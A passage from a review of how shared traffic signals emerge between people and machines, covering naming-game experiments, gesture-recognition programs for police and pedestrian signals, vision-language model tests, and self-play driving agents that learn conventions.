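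In this example, the observers' impressions are connected only because both depend on whether the car will yield, so a single sign for "yielding" would capture everything they have in common. Taniguchi and colleagues show that whenever objects fall into categories, the category is a candidate for a shared word. But if both observers can also tell how hard the car is braking, their impressions will have more in common than the word "yielding" conveys.

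Two experiments tested this with the naming game. In 16 runs with 256 artificial objects of four kinds, players sorted the objects into their kinds more accurately on average than players who accepted every name or didn't communicate. In ten runs with images of ten scanned objects, players of the naming game again did better than those who accepted every name, both at sorting the objects and at agreeing on names. A central program reached even higher agreement but was not detectably better at sorting.

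Groups of up to 16 players also sorted the artificial objects better when they communicated than when they didn't. However, every player in these groups started with labels from one player's sorting, so this doesn't show that a large group can build a vocabulary from nothing.

The derivation assumes joint attention, which road users can't take for granted. A pedestrian looking at a phone is not attending to the same conflict as the driver watching them. Emily and the driver in the side road could both see the same flash and still connect it with different moves. The theory explains how a shared sign could develop once two people know what they are both looking at, but road users often find that difficult to establish.

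### Do road users need to think alike?

Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, criticise the active inference account by Vasil and colleagues, in which people communicate to gather evidence that their minds are alike. They first object that many joint tasks need people to do different things. Two people carrying a couch have the same goal, but one has to walk forwards and the other backwards. A defender could reply that the two still agree on an overall plan, but Tison and Poirier answer that people who already have a plan keep giving each other instructions to adjust what the other does.

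Requests cause a related problem. A mother who tells her son to tie his shoes won't be satisfied if he merely wants to tie them. Similarly, a pedestrian who holds out an arm wants the car to stop, whatever the driver thinks.

Vasil and colleagues' account also doesn't specify which beliefs people should align. Two people cooking together could align their beliefs about tomorrow's weather by discussing it, but that wouldn't help them find the flour they need.

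Tison and Poirier propose an alternative within active inference. They think people communicate to further a shared activity, by changing which actions stand out to one another as worth taking. On this view, a driver's beckoning hand makes crossing more inviting to a pedestrian.

This seems to describe road signals better, since many of them are requests, and a conflict over space usually ends with two road users doing different things. But road users still need a shared mapping, because a beckoning hand won't make crossing inviting to a pedestrian who takes it as a warning. Collective predictive coding is less open to the criticism than Vasil and colleagues' account, because it requires a sign to improve each agent's predictions of its own observations, and those predictions can differ.

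A more general complaint is that free-energy theories, including active inference and collective predictive coding, are hard to test. If researchers can choose the preferences after seeing the behaviour, they can describe almost any behaviour as reducing uncertainty or meeting a preference. This criticism is fair for the broadest claims, such as the speculation by Taniguchi and colleagues in 2023 that whole societies minimise free energy by developing symbols.

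The naming game is easier to test because its rule predicts how often a listener should accept a name. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment to check this prediction with people who sorted and named objects. But drivers at a narrow gap may not follow the rule, even if people do when they name objects without time pressure.

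### Do driving world models represent gestures?

Companies and universities now train large world models on recorded drives and use them to simulate traffic for automated vehicles. These models could in principle do what the second learner does at the crossing, because they can predict how a scene would continue under different conditions. To learn what a gesture means, a model has to represent both the gesture and how it affects what other road users do.

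*Apollo World* describes a model that represents each road user by its position, speed, heading, acceleration, size and category, and by status flags such as whether it is reversing or crossing. The model builds each road user's response from short movements, chosen from a set of 2,048 for that category. It handles implicit communication well. When simulated road users could react to the automated vehicle instead of replaying a recording, the share of ordinary scenes without a collision rose from 92% to 99%.

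But the description of a road user doesn't include hand gestures. A status flag couldn't work as a signal either, because the model keeps these flags fixed as it moves the road users forward. Another part of the system turns boxes representing road users into realistic camera images. It might happen to draw a pedestrian with a raised hand, but the part that predicts responses would receive no information about the hand.

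Waymo (2026) can replay a recorded scene with a different action by its own vehicle, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. This applies the second learner's method to a movement instead of a signal. The scenes Waymo wants to simulate include negotiating passage in a narrow lane, much like the gap between the parked vans. Its announcement doesn't mention gestures or headlight flashes.

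Some models do represent the body. *MAD* (Rahimi, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that first predicts a scene as moving skeletons of pedestrians and cars, then turns them into realistic video. A skeleton can show a raised arm, which a box can't. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that can change people's poses in a generated scene. However, a model can generate a convincing wave without having learned how drivers respond to one.

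The usual tests of driving world models would not reveal whether simulated cars respond to pedestrians' gestures. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark with more than twenty measures, includes how realistic pedestrians look, but a pedestrian can look realistic while every car ignores their gestures. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey, found that real-time interaction was still largely absent from driving world models. Baidu's model has since added real-time interaction, but only through movement.

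*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on vehicles that share information and predictions. Its list of physical cues to intent includes turn indicators, brake lights and pedestrians' posture, gaze and crossing motion, but does not include hand gestures. It also reports that most evaluations rely on simulations, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

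Simulated pedestrians are becoming more lifelike in other ways. *HABIT* (2025) adds thousands of recorded human movements to a driving simulator because the simulator's standard pedestrians are too predictable. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) checks a learned pedestrian against ten crossing behaviours known from earlier research. Both improve the pedestrian's behaviour, not predictions of how drivers respond to a gesture.

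There seems to be no published test of whether a driving world model's traffic predictions change when someone gestures. The closest is *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), an early trial of vision-language models, which take in images and respond in words. It reports that the models failed to capture what pedestrians' gestures meant for the traffic. Those models are now well out of date, and describing a gesture is a different task from predicting its effect.

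A proper test would be fairly simple. Researchers could make two versions of a recorded scene, one in which the pedestrian holds out an arm and one in which they don't, and have the world model continue each version many times. If cars stopped equally often in both, the model would have learned nothing about the gesture's effect.

If cars stopped more often after the gesture, researchers would still have to compare the difference with real drivers' behavior. A model that learns to predict recordings could easily learn the same false meaning as the counter, since the recordings would show cars stopping after waves of thanks.

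Ordinary training also does little to make a model learn about gestures. If pedestrians gestured in 4% of encounters and changed the outcome in a quarter of those, ignoring gestures would make a model wrong in only 1% of encounters. Developers could give more weight to encounters with gestures, as Baidu does for less common kinds of interaction, but they would need enough examples. Mahdi and colleagues point out that datasets of pedestrians' gestures are still scarce, especially from real traffic.

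## How can a machine be taught to read human gestures and signals?

An automated vehicle can use a gesture only if its software detects the movement and connects it with an intention. Engineers have tried several ways to make that connection. They have made the most progress with traffic officers, who use a small set of large, official gestures, and the least with pedestrians, whose gestures are brief and informal. Nearly all the results come from software tested on recordings, most of which show people acting out the gestures.

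### From a movement to a decision

Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a junction where the light is green, and holds out an arm towards an automated vehicle. The vehicle has to do six things:

1. Detect the officer and the arm, which may fill only a small part of the camera image.
2. Separate the gesture from other movement, such as the officer checking a watch.
3. Work out whom the gesture is for.
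4. Assign it a meaning, such as "stop".
5. Combine that meaning with the traffic rules and with how everyone is moving. Here the officer outranks the green light.
6. Act, or hold back if the meaning is still unclear.

Errors accumulate across the six steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the vehicle gets all six right only 74% of the time. Most published accuracy figures cover only one or two steps, so a complete system would be less accurate than those figures.

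Working out whom a gesture is for depends largely on geometry. In *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) point out that a gesture meaning "stop" to one driver can mean "go" to another approaching at a right angle. They therefore rotated each of their 250 recordings to match the viewpoint of every car involved, which gave 550 views. Sound may help too. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes using whistles and sirens to recognise that a scene is abnormal and to link an officer's gesture to the intended vehicle.

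Developers can supply the meaning itself in four ways:

| Source of the meaning | What developers need | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A table written by hand | An expert who knows the signals and roughly how often people use them | The table has no entry for an unexpected signal |
| Human annotators | Recordings in which people have marked every gesture | The program learns clear, staged gestures that are rare on the street |
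| What road users did next | A great deal of recorded traffic | The program mistakes a coincidence for a meaning |
| A general vision-language model | Only a prompt | The model names the gesture but chooses the wrong response |

### A table written by hand

Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, built an early model that maps the signals and movements of cars on a highway to their drivers' manoeuvres. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. The driver's surroundings, preferred speed and intended exit influence the choice of manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre influences the turn indicator and the car's movement. The program uses Bayes' rule to infer the manoeuvre from the observed effects.

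In the worked example, you are driving in the middle of three lanes and the car behind you moves into the right lane. The model estimates a 64% chance that the driver is simply moving over and a 35% chance that they are passing you on the right. The same movement has a 53% chance of being a pass if a car to your left blocks the usual side for passing, and a 61% chance if no other cars are nearby.

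The model includes an indicator, though the example doesn't use it. Its tables allow for drivers who forget to signal or signal wrongly, but Pynadath and Wellman don't print the probabilities. The model also connects successive signals, because a driver who didn't signal the first lane change is unlikely to signal the second.

Invented numbers show what this adds. Start with the 35% chance of a pass, and suppose that 60% of passing drivers indicate left before moving back, while 2% of the others do so by mistake. For drivers who didn't signal the first lane change, suppose that only 10% of those who are passing will signal the second:

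| What the program observes | Chance that the driver is passing |
|---|---|
| Left indicator | 94% |
| No indicator | 18% |
| No indicator, from a driver who didn't signal the first lane change either | 33% |

In general, a missing signal is fairly good evidence that a driver will not pass, but it is almost no evidence if the driver seems never to signal.

The big advantage of a hand-written mapping is that an engineer can inspect it and correct a single number. The drawback is that somebody has to anticipate every case. This model doesn't include headlight flashes, and adding them would require separate probabilities for places such as the invented A and B. It also assumes perfect sensors, so it doesn't address the problem of detecting the lamp. Pynadath and Wellman show that the reasoning works but don't compare its predictions with real drivers' behavior.

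### Gestures labelled by people

Labels from human annotators can replace the expert's guesses. The annotators watch recordings and mark what each gesture means, and a program learns which movements go with which label.

Wiederer and colleagues recorded gestures indoors because they weren't allowed to stage them in real traffic. Five actors in motion-capture suits stood on a marked-out junction and directed imaginary cars for a total of 140 minutes. Annotators labelled every moment as "stop", "go", "clear" or inactive. For realism, the actors also rubbed their hands, put on sunglasses and looked at their watches. They began with standard European gestures and could improvise in later repetitions, so the recordings are more varied than a set of textbook gestures.

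Chinese traffic police use eight standard commands, and researchers have published several collections of them. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, criticises one collection of 21 videos in which people imitate the commands, sometimes indoors. The collection's labels also start later than the gestures, to give programs time to gather evidence, so a program trained on them could learn to recognise gestures late.

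*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) used another Chinese collection, with about two and a half hours of video. Its program tracks 17 points on the officer's body, such as wrists and elbows, and gives less weight to points it can't locate reliably. It processes about two seconds of video at a time and uses only past frames, as a vehicle on the road would have to.

The program classified 93% of the test windows correctly. That figure needs a comparison, because officers spend much of the time not gesturing, and a program that always answered "no gesture" would score 57%. A better measure starts from two numbers for each command. Precision is the share of the program's "stop" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real "stop" gestures that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

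F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "stop", precision was 81% and recall 91%, which gives an F1 of 0.86. The average F1 over all nine classes was 0.92, whereas always answering "no gesture" would average 0.08.

The same lead researchers later combined two programs in Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), *GestureFuse*. One concentrates on how the joints move together, and the other on how the movement develops over time. Each gives a probability for every command, and the system takes a weighted average:

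combined probability = *w* × first program + (1 − *w*) × second program

In one test clip of an officer signalling, the first program gave "forward" a probability of nearly 100%, while the second gave "left turn" 55%. Their weighted average, with *w* at 0.53, put "forward" first at 72%, and "forward" was the correct command. Averaging can't correct the error when both programs rank the same wrong command first.

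GestureFuse was right in 89% of cases on a newer version of the Chinese collection. It did best when the officer faced the camera (average F1 score of 0.89) and worst when the officer was filmed from the side (about 0.76). It also uses frames recorded after the moment it is classifying, so it can't yet run in a moving vehicle. Other researchers are working on both problems. *Fast Real-Time Pipeline for Robust Arm Gesture Recognition* (2025) describes a test with people turned up to 45 degrees away from the camera. However, seven of its eight labels describe a posture or movement, such as a clockwise circle with the right hand, so someone still has to decide what those movements mean.

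For pedestrians, Mahdi and colleagues selected 180 staged outdoor clips and trimmed each one to the gesture. Their program measures where the hands are and how fast they move, relative to the size of the torso. Adding speed to position raised overall accuracy from 83% to 87%, and accuracy for "stop" from 59% to 71%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 54 clips, 17 of them showing "stop", in which case the improvement for "stop" would be two clips.

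"Stop" was among the hardest gestures for all three programs:

| | RSC-GestureNet | GestureFuse | Mahdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gesturing | Traffic officers | Traffic officers | Pedestrians |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| "Stop" gestures recognised | 91% | At most 78% | 71% |
| What the program usually mistakes "stop" for | No gesture | No gesture | Go, thanks or a greeting |

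The columns come from different recordings, so they can't be used to tell which program is best. Still, they show that a program's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it recognizes the command that matters most for safety.

### Knowing when to wait

Li, Gao and Fu trained their program to avoid mistaking "stop" for a command to move, and it rarely makes that mistake. It classifies almost all of the "stop" gestures it misses as "no gesture". This would do no harm at a red light, but at a green light a vehicle that detects no gesture would normally drive on, so the error could be just as dangerous as reading "stop" as "forward". However, the program gives a new answer about every quarter of a second, so it may correct itself before the vehicle reaches the officer.

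The program can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. If it answers in 99% of cases, about 6% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only in the 90% where its confidence is highest, about 3% are wrong.

How sure a vehicle needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Suppose that driving on against a "stop" is 50 times as bad as waiting needlessly for an officer who meant "go". The vehicle should then go only if:

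50 × P(stop) < 1 × P(go)

If "stop" and "go" are the only possibilities, the chance of "stop" has to be below about 2% before the vehicle proceeds. A vehicle that is 90% sure of "go" should still wait. RSC-GestureNet issues a command once its confidence exceeds 51%, which may be reasonable for naming the most likely gesture but is far too low for entering a junction. The software that plans the vehicle's movement therefore needs the probabilities of all the commands, not just the name of the most likely one. It also needs a safe action to take while it is unsure, such as slowing down, because an approaching vehicle can't just postpone its decision.

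### Indicators, brake lights and hazard lights

Vehicle lamps have official meanings, so most of the difficulty is in detecting them. A flashing indicator is off about half the time, so a program has to follow the same vehicle through several images. Hazard lights are both indicators flashing together, so if a parked van hides one side of a car, the car's hazard lights look exactly like a turn signal. The program may then interpret "I've stopped here" as "I'm about to pull out".

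*TLD* (2024) presents what it calls the first large dataset for detecting tail lights, with separate labels for brake lights and turn signals. Its method detects each vehicle, tracks it through a sequence of images, and classifies the state of its tail lights. This detects the signals and captures part of their meaning, but it is useful to an automated vehicle only if it improves the forecast of what the other car will do.

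Published tests of that benefit are hard to find. A good one would train the same forecasting program twice, once with the state of the lamps and once without, and compare the results on the same traffic. It should also report lane changes and turns separately from ordinary driving. Suppose that 10% of cars are about to change lanes, that 60% of those indicate, and that 2% of the other cars have an indicator on by mistake. A program that always predicts "stays in lane" is right 90% of the time but misses every lane change. One that predicts a lane change whenever an indicator is on raises overall accuracy only to 94%, but it finds 60% of the lane changes.

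Some of that advantage would disappear if the forecasting program could already tell from a car's drift that it was changing lanes. The lamps should help most in the second or two before the car starts to move sideways.

### Meanings taken from what happened next

Annotators are slow and expensive, and they can only guess what a stranger in a video intended. Developers could instead label each gesture by what happens next in the recording. If a pedestrian makes a gesture and then stays on the kerb, the program records the gesture as a sign of waiting. With enough examples, it can estimate the probability of each outcome given the gesture and the situation.

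This works better for some messages than for others. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* distinguishes what a sender intends to do from what the sender wants others to do. The sender's next move is decent evidence of what the sender intended to do, but evidence of what the sender wanted from others has to come from the receiver, who may have misunderstood or ignored the request.

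A program that labels each gesture with the pedestrian's next move can confuse the gesture's meaning with the effect of the driver's response. Suppose 100 pedestrians swing an arm sideways to let a car go first. In 70 cases the driver goes and the pedestrian waits. In the other 30 the driver stays put, and 24 of the pedestrians eventually give up and cross. The program will learn that the gesture means "I'll wait" only 76% of the time, although all 100 pedestrians meant that.

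The newcomer at the crossing made a related mistake by concluding that waving stops cars, when those cars would have stopped anyway. A developer can reduce both errors by accounting for the movements before the gesture and recording who moved first after it.

A shortage of data is another obstacle. The JAAD clips record what drivers and pedestrians did at each crossing, so they could supply such labels. But Rasouli and colleagues counted only 13 hand gestures among pedestrians' responses in the clips, compared with 71 cases in which the pedestrian stopped. Thirteen examples are far too few for learning what a hand gesture means in different situations. Letting copies of a program practise with one another would produce as much data as needed, but the copies could settle on meanings that people don't share.

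### Asking a general model

Vision-language models have learned from enormous numbers of pictures and texts, so they may already connect a raised palm with "stop". A developer could show such a model a video and ask what the pedestrian wants, without collecting any examples of gestures.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested this in 2025 with three models small enough to run inside a vehicle: VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2. They made two datasets. The first has eight short clips of one actor in front of a white wall, making gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and hailing a ride. The second has 18 recordings of real streets during a bicycle race, with police directing traffic. Only the acted clips have labels, so the scores don't measure how well the models read gestures on real streets.

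The researchers cut the clips into segments of eight frames and asked the models to choose one of nine meanings for each. They put descriptions written by licensed drivers through the same classification:

| | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions | 72% | 0.70 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 52% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 0.14 |

Qwen2 labeled 56 of the 62 segments "stop" and the other six "hail". Its 33% accuracy therefore probably reflects how common "stop" was in the clips more than any ability to tell gestures apart.

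The human result is also surprisingly low. Eight frames last only about a quarter of a second, which is often too short to show a complete gesture. In one segment, the actor pushes both palms back and forth to tell the driver to reverse. VideoLLaMA2 and Qwen2 described this as "stop", and a human annotator who had seen the whole video and its title wrote that the actor seemed to be signalling to stop or slow down. The models' mistake was therefore understandable, though VideoLLaMA2 produced the same answer from the entire clip.

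Two other measures were less informative. One compared the wording of each description with a reference description, on a scale where 1 means identical. The models' descriptions averaged between 0.44 and 0.50 and the humans' averaged 0.54, so this measure hardly separates good descriptions from bad ones. For the other, a participant acted out the descriptions and the researchers compared the poses with the original video, but they reported the result for only one gesture.

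*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* used real traffic instead. In January 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, still frames from 69 JAAD clips and asked whether a pedestrian was gesturing to the vehicle. The original annotators had marked a gesture in 23 of the clips, and GPT-4o missed it or was unsure in 21 of those. In the other 46 clips, it wrongly reported a gesture or was unsure in 26, often because someone was near the vehicle or looking at it.

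Most of the missed gestures were small and quick, such as a hand raised only to the waist or chest, sometimes while holding a shopping bag. The human labels weren't perfect either, since the researcher who checked the clips couldn't find one of the annotated nods even after repeated viewing. The study aimed to find out why recognition fails, not to measure how often. GPT-4o also received 50 frames from each gesture clip but only 10 from each of the others. Still, two correct out of 23 is a very poor result for the first two steps.

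When a gesture is easy to see, models can have the opposite problem of naming it correctly but choosing the wrong response. In *SafeGesture*, Kim, Afroogh and Jiao (2026) showed five models clear photographs of six hand gestures, told them where the person was, and asked them to name the gesture and choose the right response. GPT-4o named 98% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response in only 53% of cases. When the researchers named the gesture for it, that figure rose only to 56%.

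The correct answers came from a table that the researchers and their colleagues agreed on, which is itself a hand-written mapping. It covers eight settings, including these three:

| Gesture | Person in a lane with moving traffic | Person at a crosswalk, one vehicle stopped | No information about the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open palm | Stop at once | Slow down or watch closely | Check first |
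| Fist | Slow down or watch closely | Check first | Check first |
| Pointing finger | Slow down or watch closely | Slow down or watch closely | Check first |
| Thumb and little finger out | Slow down or watch closely | No action | Check first |
| Thumb up | Slow down or watch closely | No action | No action |
| Finger to the lips | Check first | Check first | Check first |

The table shows that this test mixes the meaning of a gesture with the danger of the situation. A thumb up doesn't mean "slow down", but a vehicle should slow down in the first setting because a person is standing in a lane with moving traffic, whatever gesture they make. A model can therefore fail the test even if it interprets the gesture correctly. Nobody has measured how often people would agree with the table.

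Kim and colleagues stress that a simple rule, which gives each gesture its most common answer and ignores the setting, does better than any of the models. It is right 62.5% of the time. But the researchers built the rule from the same answers used to test it, and the eight settings and six gestures make only 48 combinations. The rule gets 30 right, while GPT-4o gets 27 when it is given the gesture. A difference of three combinations is weak evidence that the model is worse than the rule.

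The results on uncertainty are more worrying. "Check first" was the right answer in a quarter of the cases. GPT-4o chose it about as often as it should have, though frequently for the wrong pictures. Of the other four models, one chose it 16 times in 4,800 cases and the rest never did. Three of those four tended to report danger where there was none, while GPT-4o more often failed to react when it should have. A vehicle that made the first error would keep braking for people who were only saying hello, and one that made the second might drive past a warning.

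All of these models are now old. Kim and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since then. There seems to be no published test of a current leading model on traffic gestures. The scores therefore help identify which steps to test, but they don't measure what the best models can do today. A model that passes would also have to answer quickly enough to be useful, and Hu and colleagues report that the delay and reliability of language models in driving remain open questions.

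### What vehicle companies have published

Companies' publications only partly show which gestures and signals their vehicles can recognise. Three of the four researchers behind the 2020 dataset of traffic officers' gestures worked at Mercedes-Benz. The team reports that programs trained on its indoor recordings also worked on real scenes, where the software first had to find the officer in a camera image. This result concerns a research method and doesn't establish what the company's cars recognise.

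The descriptions of Baidu's and Waymo's driving world models don't mention hand gestures, but they are about simulators, and the software in the companies' vehicles may well do more. The bicycle-race recordings came from a Tesla's cameras, but Bossen and colleagues didn't test Tesla's driving software on them.

If a company claims that its vehicles recognise hand signals, the most useful detail is how many "stop" gestures they miss, and at what distances and angles. It also matters whether the test used police officers, actors or ordinary pedestrians with a bag in one hand.

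## Can machines arrive at human conventions by practising with one another?

Copies of a driving program can practise with one another in a simulator, a method called self-play, which produces far more experience than any collection of recorded gestures. The copies usually arrive at a convention, because they do badly until they have one, but it may not be the one people use. Simulations suggest that adding a small amount of recorded human driving brings a program's movements much closer to those of people. There is hardly any evidence that this also works for gestures or lamps.

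### Why the reward doesn't pick a side of the road

In self-play, one program controls every car on a simulated street. It tries different actions, is rewarded for good outcomes and penalised for bad ones, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to rewards. This works very well for chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, no opponent can exploit a strategy once self-play has fully settled on it. But a driver's best choice often depends on what other drivers happen to do.

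Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. In this invented example, passing safely is worth 1 to each car and a crash costs each of them 5:

| | Car B keeps left | Car B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car A keeps left | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Car A keeps right | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

Keeping left and keeping right work equally well if both cars do the same, so the reward favours neither convention. Chance events early in training decide which one the program learns. If each convention emerges in half of all training runs, cars from separate runs will crash in 50% of their meetings on average, even though cars from the same run never crash with each other. The two codes in Lewis's signalling game present the same problem.

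Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, saw this happen in a simple traffic game. Ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. They earned 1 point for reaching a goal, and lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one type of group earned much less when it joined nine agents from the other. The researchers report points rather than crashes, so they give no measured figure to compare with the 50%.

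*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) reports a related test of cars trained by self-play, run on 10,000 traffic scenes. The cars collided 8.9% of the time among copies of themselves and 27.3% of the time among recorded human drivers. Different conventions can't explain the whole increase, because a recorded driver never brakes to avoid a crash.

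### Showing the program a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to combine self-play with a little imitation:

1. Record a few situations from the group that the program will join, along with what its members did in each.
2. Let copies of the program practise as usual.
3. At every update, also make the recorded actions more likely in the recorded situations.

The program therefore tries to increase:

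reward from practice + λ × Σ ln P(recorded action | recorded situation)

λ sets how much the recordings count, and was 1 in these experiments. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two from each agent, were enough to guide the program to the right side of the road. A program that only imitated those 20 observations drove badly.

A few observations can be enough because self-play would reach a convention anyway, and the observations only have to determine which one. If ten cars each switch to whichever side most of the others use, and six start on the right, all ten end up there. If observations of British drivers move two of those six to the left before practice begins, all ten end up on the left. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a general version of this for a simplified way of learning, in games where a convention becomes more attractive as others come closer to following it.

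Observations can lead programs to a convention that they almost never reach through self-play alone. In another of their games, two hunters earned 5 points each for reaching a stag together and nothing for reaching it alone, while a plant was always worth 1 point. Programs trained only by self-play learned to collect plants in every run, but those that had also observed successful hunters often learned to hunt. Some road courtesies could be similar, if letting others in benefits drivers only once most of them do it.

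However, the existing groups in all these games were made up of programs. The results show that a newcomer can adopt an established convention from very little data, but they don't show that 20 observations of human drivers would be enough.

### Avoiding arbitrary choices

Another approach is to train programs not to rely on arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play learns to pick one of the nine, but two programs trained separately will probably pick different ones. The best choice with a stranger is the tenth lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest.

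Other-Play finds such choices by training the program with a copy of itself and randomly swapping the labels of interchangeable things for that copy in each game. On the unmarked road, it randomly swaps left and right for one of the cars, so keeping left succeeds half the time and earns an average of −2, as does keeping right. If the cars could also crawl past each other safely for 0.9 points, Other-Play would choose to crawl, while ordinary self-play never would.

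The researchers tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players can't see their own cards and rely on a limited number of hints. The basic program averaged 23.97 with the partner it had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners trained separately. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to signal "discard your first card", but its new partner treated it as "play your second card". With Other-Play, which swapped the colours during training, the average score with separately trained partners rose to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the program was also trained to predict which cards it could play.

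Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with an ordinary self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The test was small, but it is one of the few in this area with live human partners.

The method suits cars from different manufacturers, which must deal with one another without having trained together. It suits human traffic less well, because people use arbitrary conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that programs trained to avoid specialised conventions fail to coordinate with partners who rely on them. In Britain, where everybody already keeps left, a car that crawled past everyone would be safe but a nuisance. If training kept swapping what a headlight flash means, the car would learn to ignore flashes.

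Ruling out arbitrary choices also doesn't always leave agents with an obvious one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore proposes that agents coordinate around whatever they are both paying attention to. That could help on the road, though road users often can't tell what others are looking at.

### Staying close to recorded driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky use recordings throughout training, not just to choose between a few possible conventions. They first train an imitator on 30 minutes of driving. Another program then learns by self-play, with a penalty for behaving differently from the imitator:

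penalty = Σ P(action | imitator) × ln [P(action | imitator) / P(action | program)]

The sum covers every action available in a situation. If the imitator would yield 80% of the time, the penalty is zero for a program that also yields 80% of the time, 0.19 for one that yields 50% of the time, and 1.91 for one that yields 5% of the time. The penalty had a weight of only 6% in training, so the program could still depart from the imitator if the benefit was large enough.

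In the 10,000 test scenes, this nearly halved collisions with recorded drivers:

| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions with recorded drivers | Goals reached among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44% |
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76% |

The imitator collided with recorded drivers about as rarely as the program with the penalty did, but it often failed to reach its destination. In a sample of 50 scenes, the researchers found that the program with the penalty anticipated recorded drivers better and kept farther from other vehicles. Keeping farther away would reduce collisions with almost any driver, so a shared convention can explain only part of the improvement.

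A larger version confirms that a small amount of human data can greatly reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their program the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. With self-play alone, it caused a collision with recorded traffic in 2.1% of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut this to 0.7%, and three hours cut it to 0.6%. A program that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. However, the 30 minutes of data made the self-play program leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%.

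Without human data, this program had a total collision rate of 2.7% among recorded drivers, compared with 27.3% in the 2024 experiment. The tests differ in several ways, but the drop suggests that many of the earlier collisions came from too little practice rather than from non-human conventions. The program also got some human conventions from the simulator. Each scene took road users' starting points and destinations from a real recording, so the cars typically started and finished on the correct side of the road.

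Both experiments use the path of the self-driving car that made each recording as their demonstrations, because it is the most accurate path in the data. The researchers call this human driving, but it is unclear how much of the driving a person did.

*TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalties of this kind tie a program to recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore. That is a drawback if the aim is the best possible driving, but a program that is meant to fit in with people needs some such tie. The tie can be fairly loose. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded actions in their simulator, the car left the road more than 12% of the time because the data were noisy. The program trained with the penalty left the road only 2–4% of the time in the same scenes.

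### Which road rules emerge from reward alone?

Some road rules are useful enough for programs to discover without human data. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020), simulated cars earned rewards mainly for reaching their destinations quickly without colliding. They learned to keep a safe distance, and at one junction the car that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time. They also formed lanes, especially when the road was crowded and their sensors were unreliable. When there were few cars, they instead learned to drive around the junction as if it were a roundabout.

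These rules served the same purposes as human rules but sometimes differed from them. On a one-way highway, faster and slower cars moved into separate lanes, which keeps traffic flowing. But the faster cars took the right-hand lane, where drivers in the United States and most of Europe expect slower traffic.

Gigaflow, a large-scale self-play system presented in 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. It used no human demonstrations, but its designers tuned nine parts of the reward to encourage natural and cautious driving, according to Cornelisse and colleagues.

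In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system with smaller models on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward encouraged cars to follow the direction of their lane, so the cars didn't have to discover which side of the road to use. The reward included nothing about yielding at the lines that mark yield and stop signs.

The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with such a line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the lines from the cars, the order changed in only one encounter. The cars evidently settled who went first without relying on the lines that tell human drivers who should yield.

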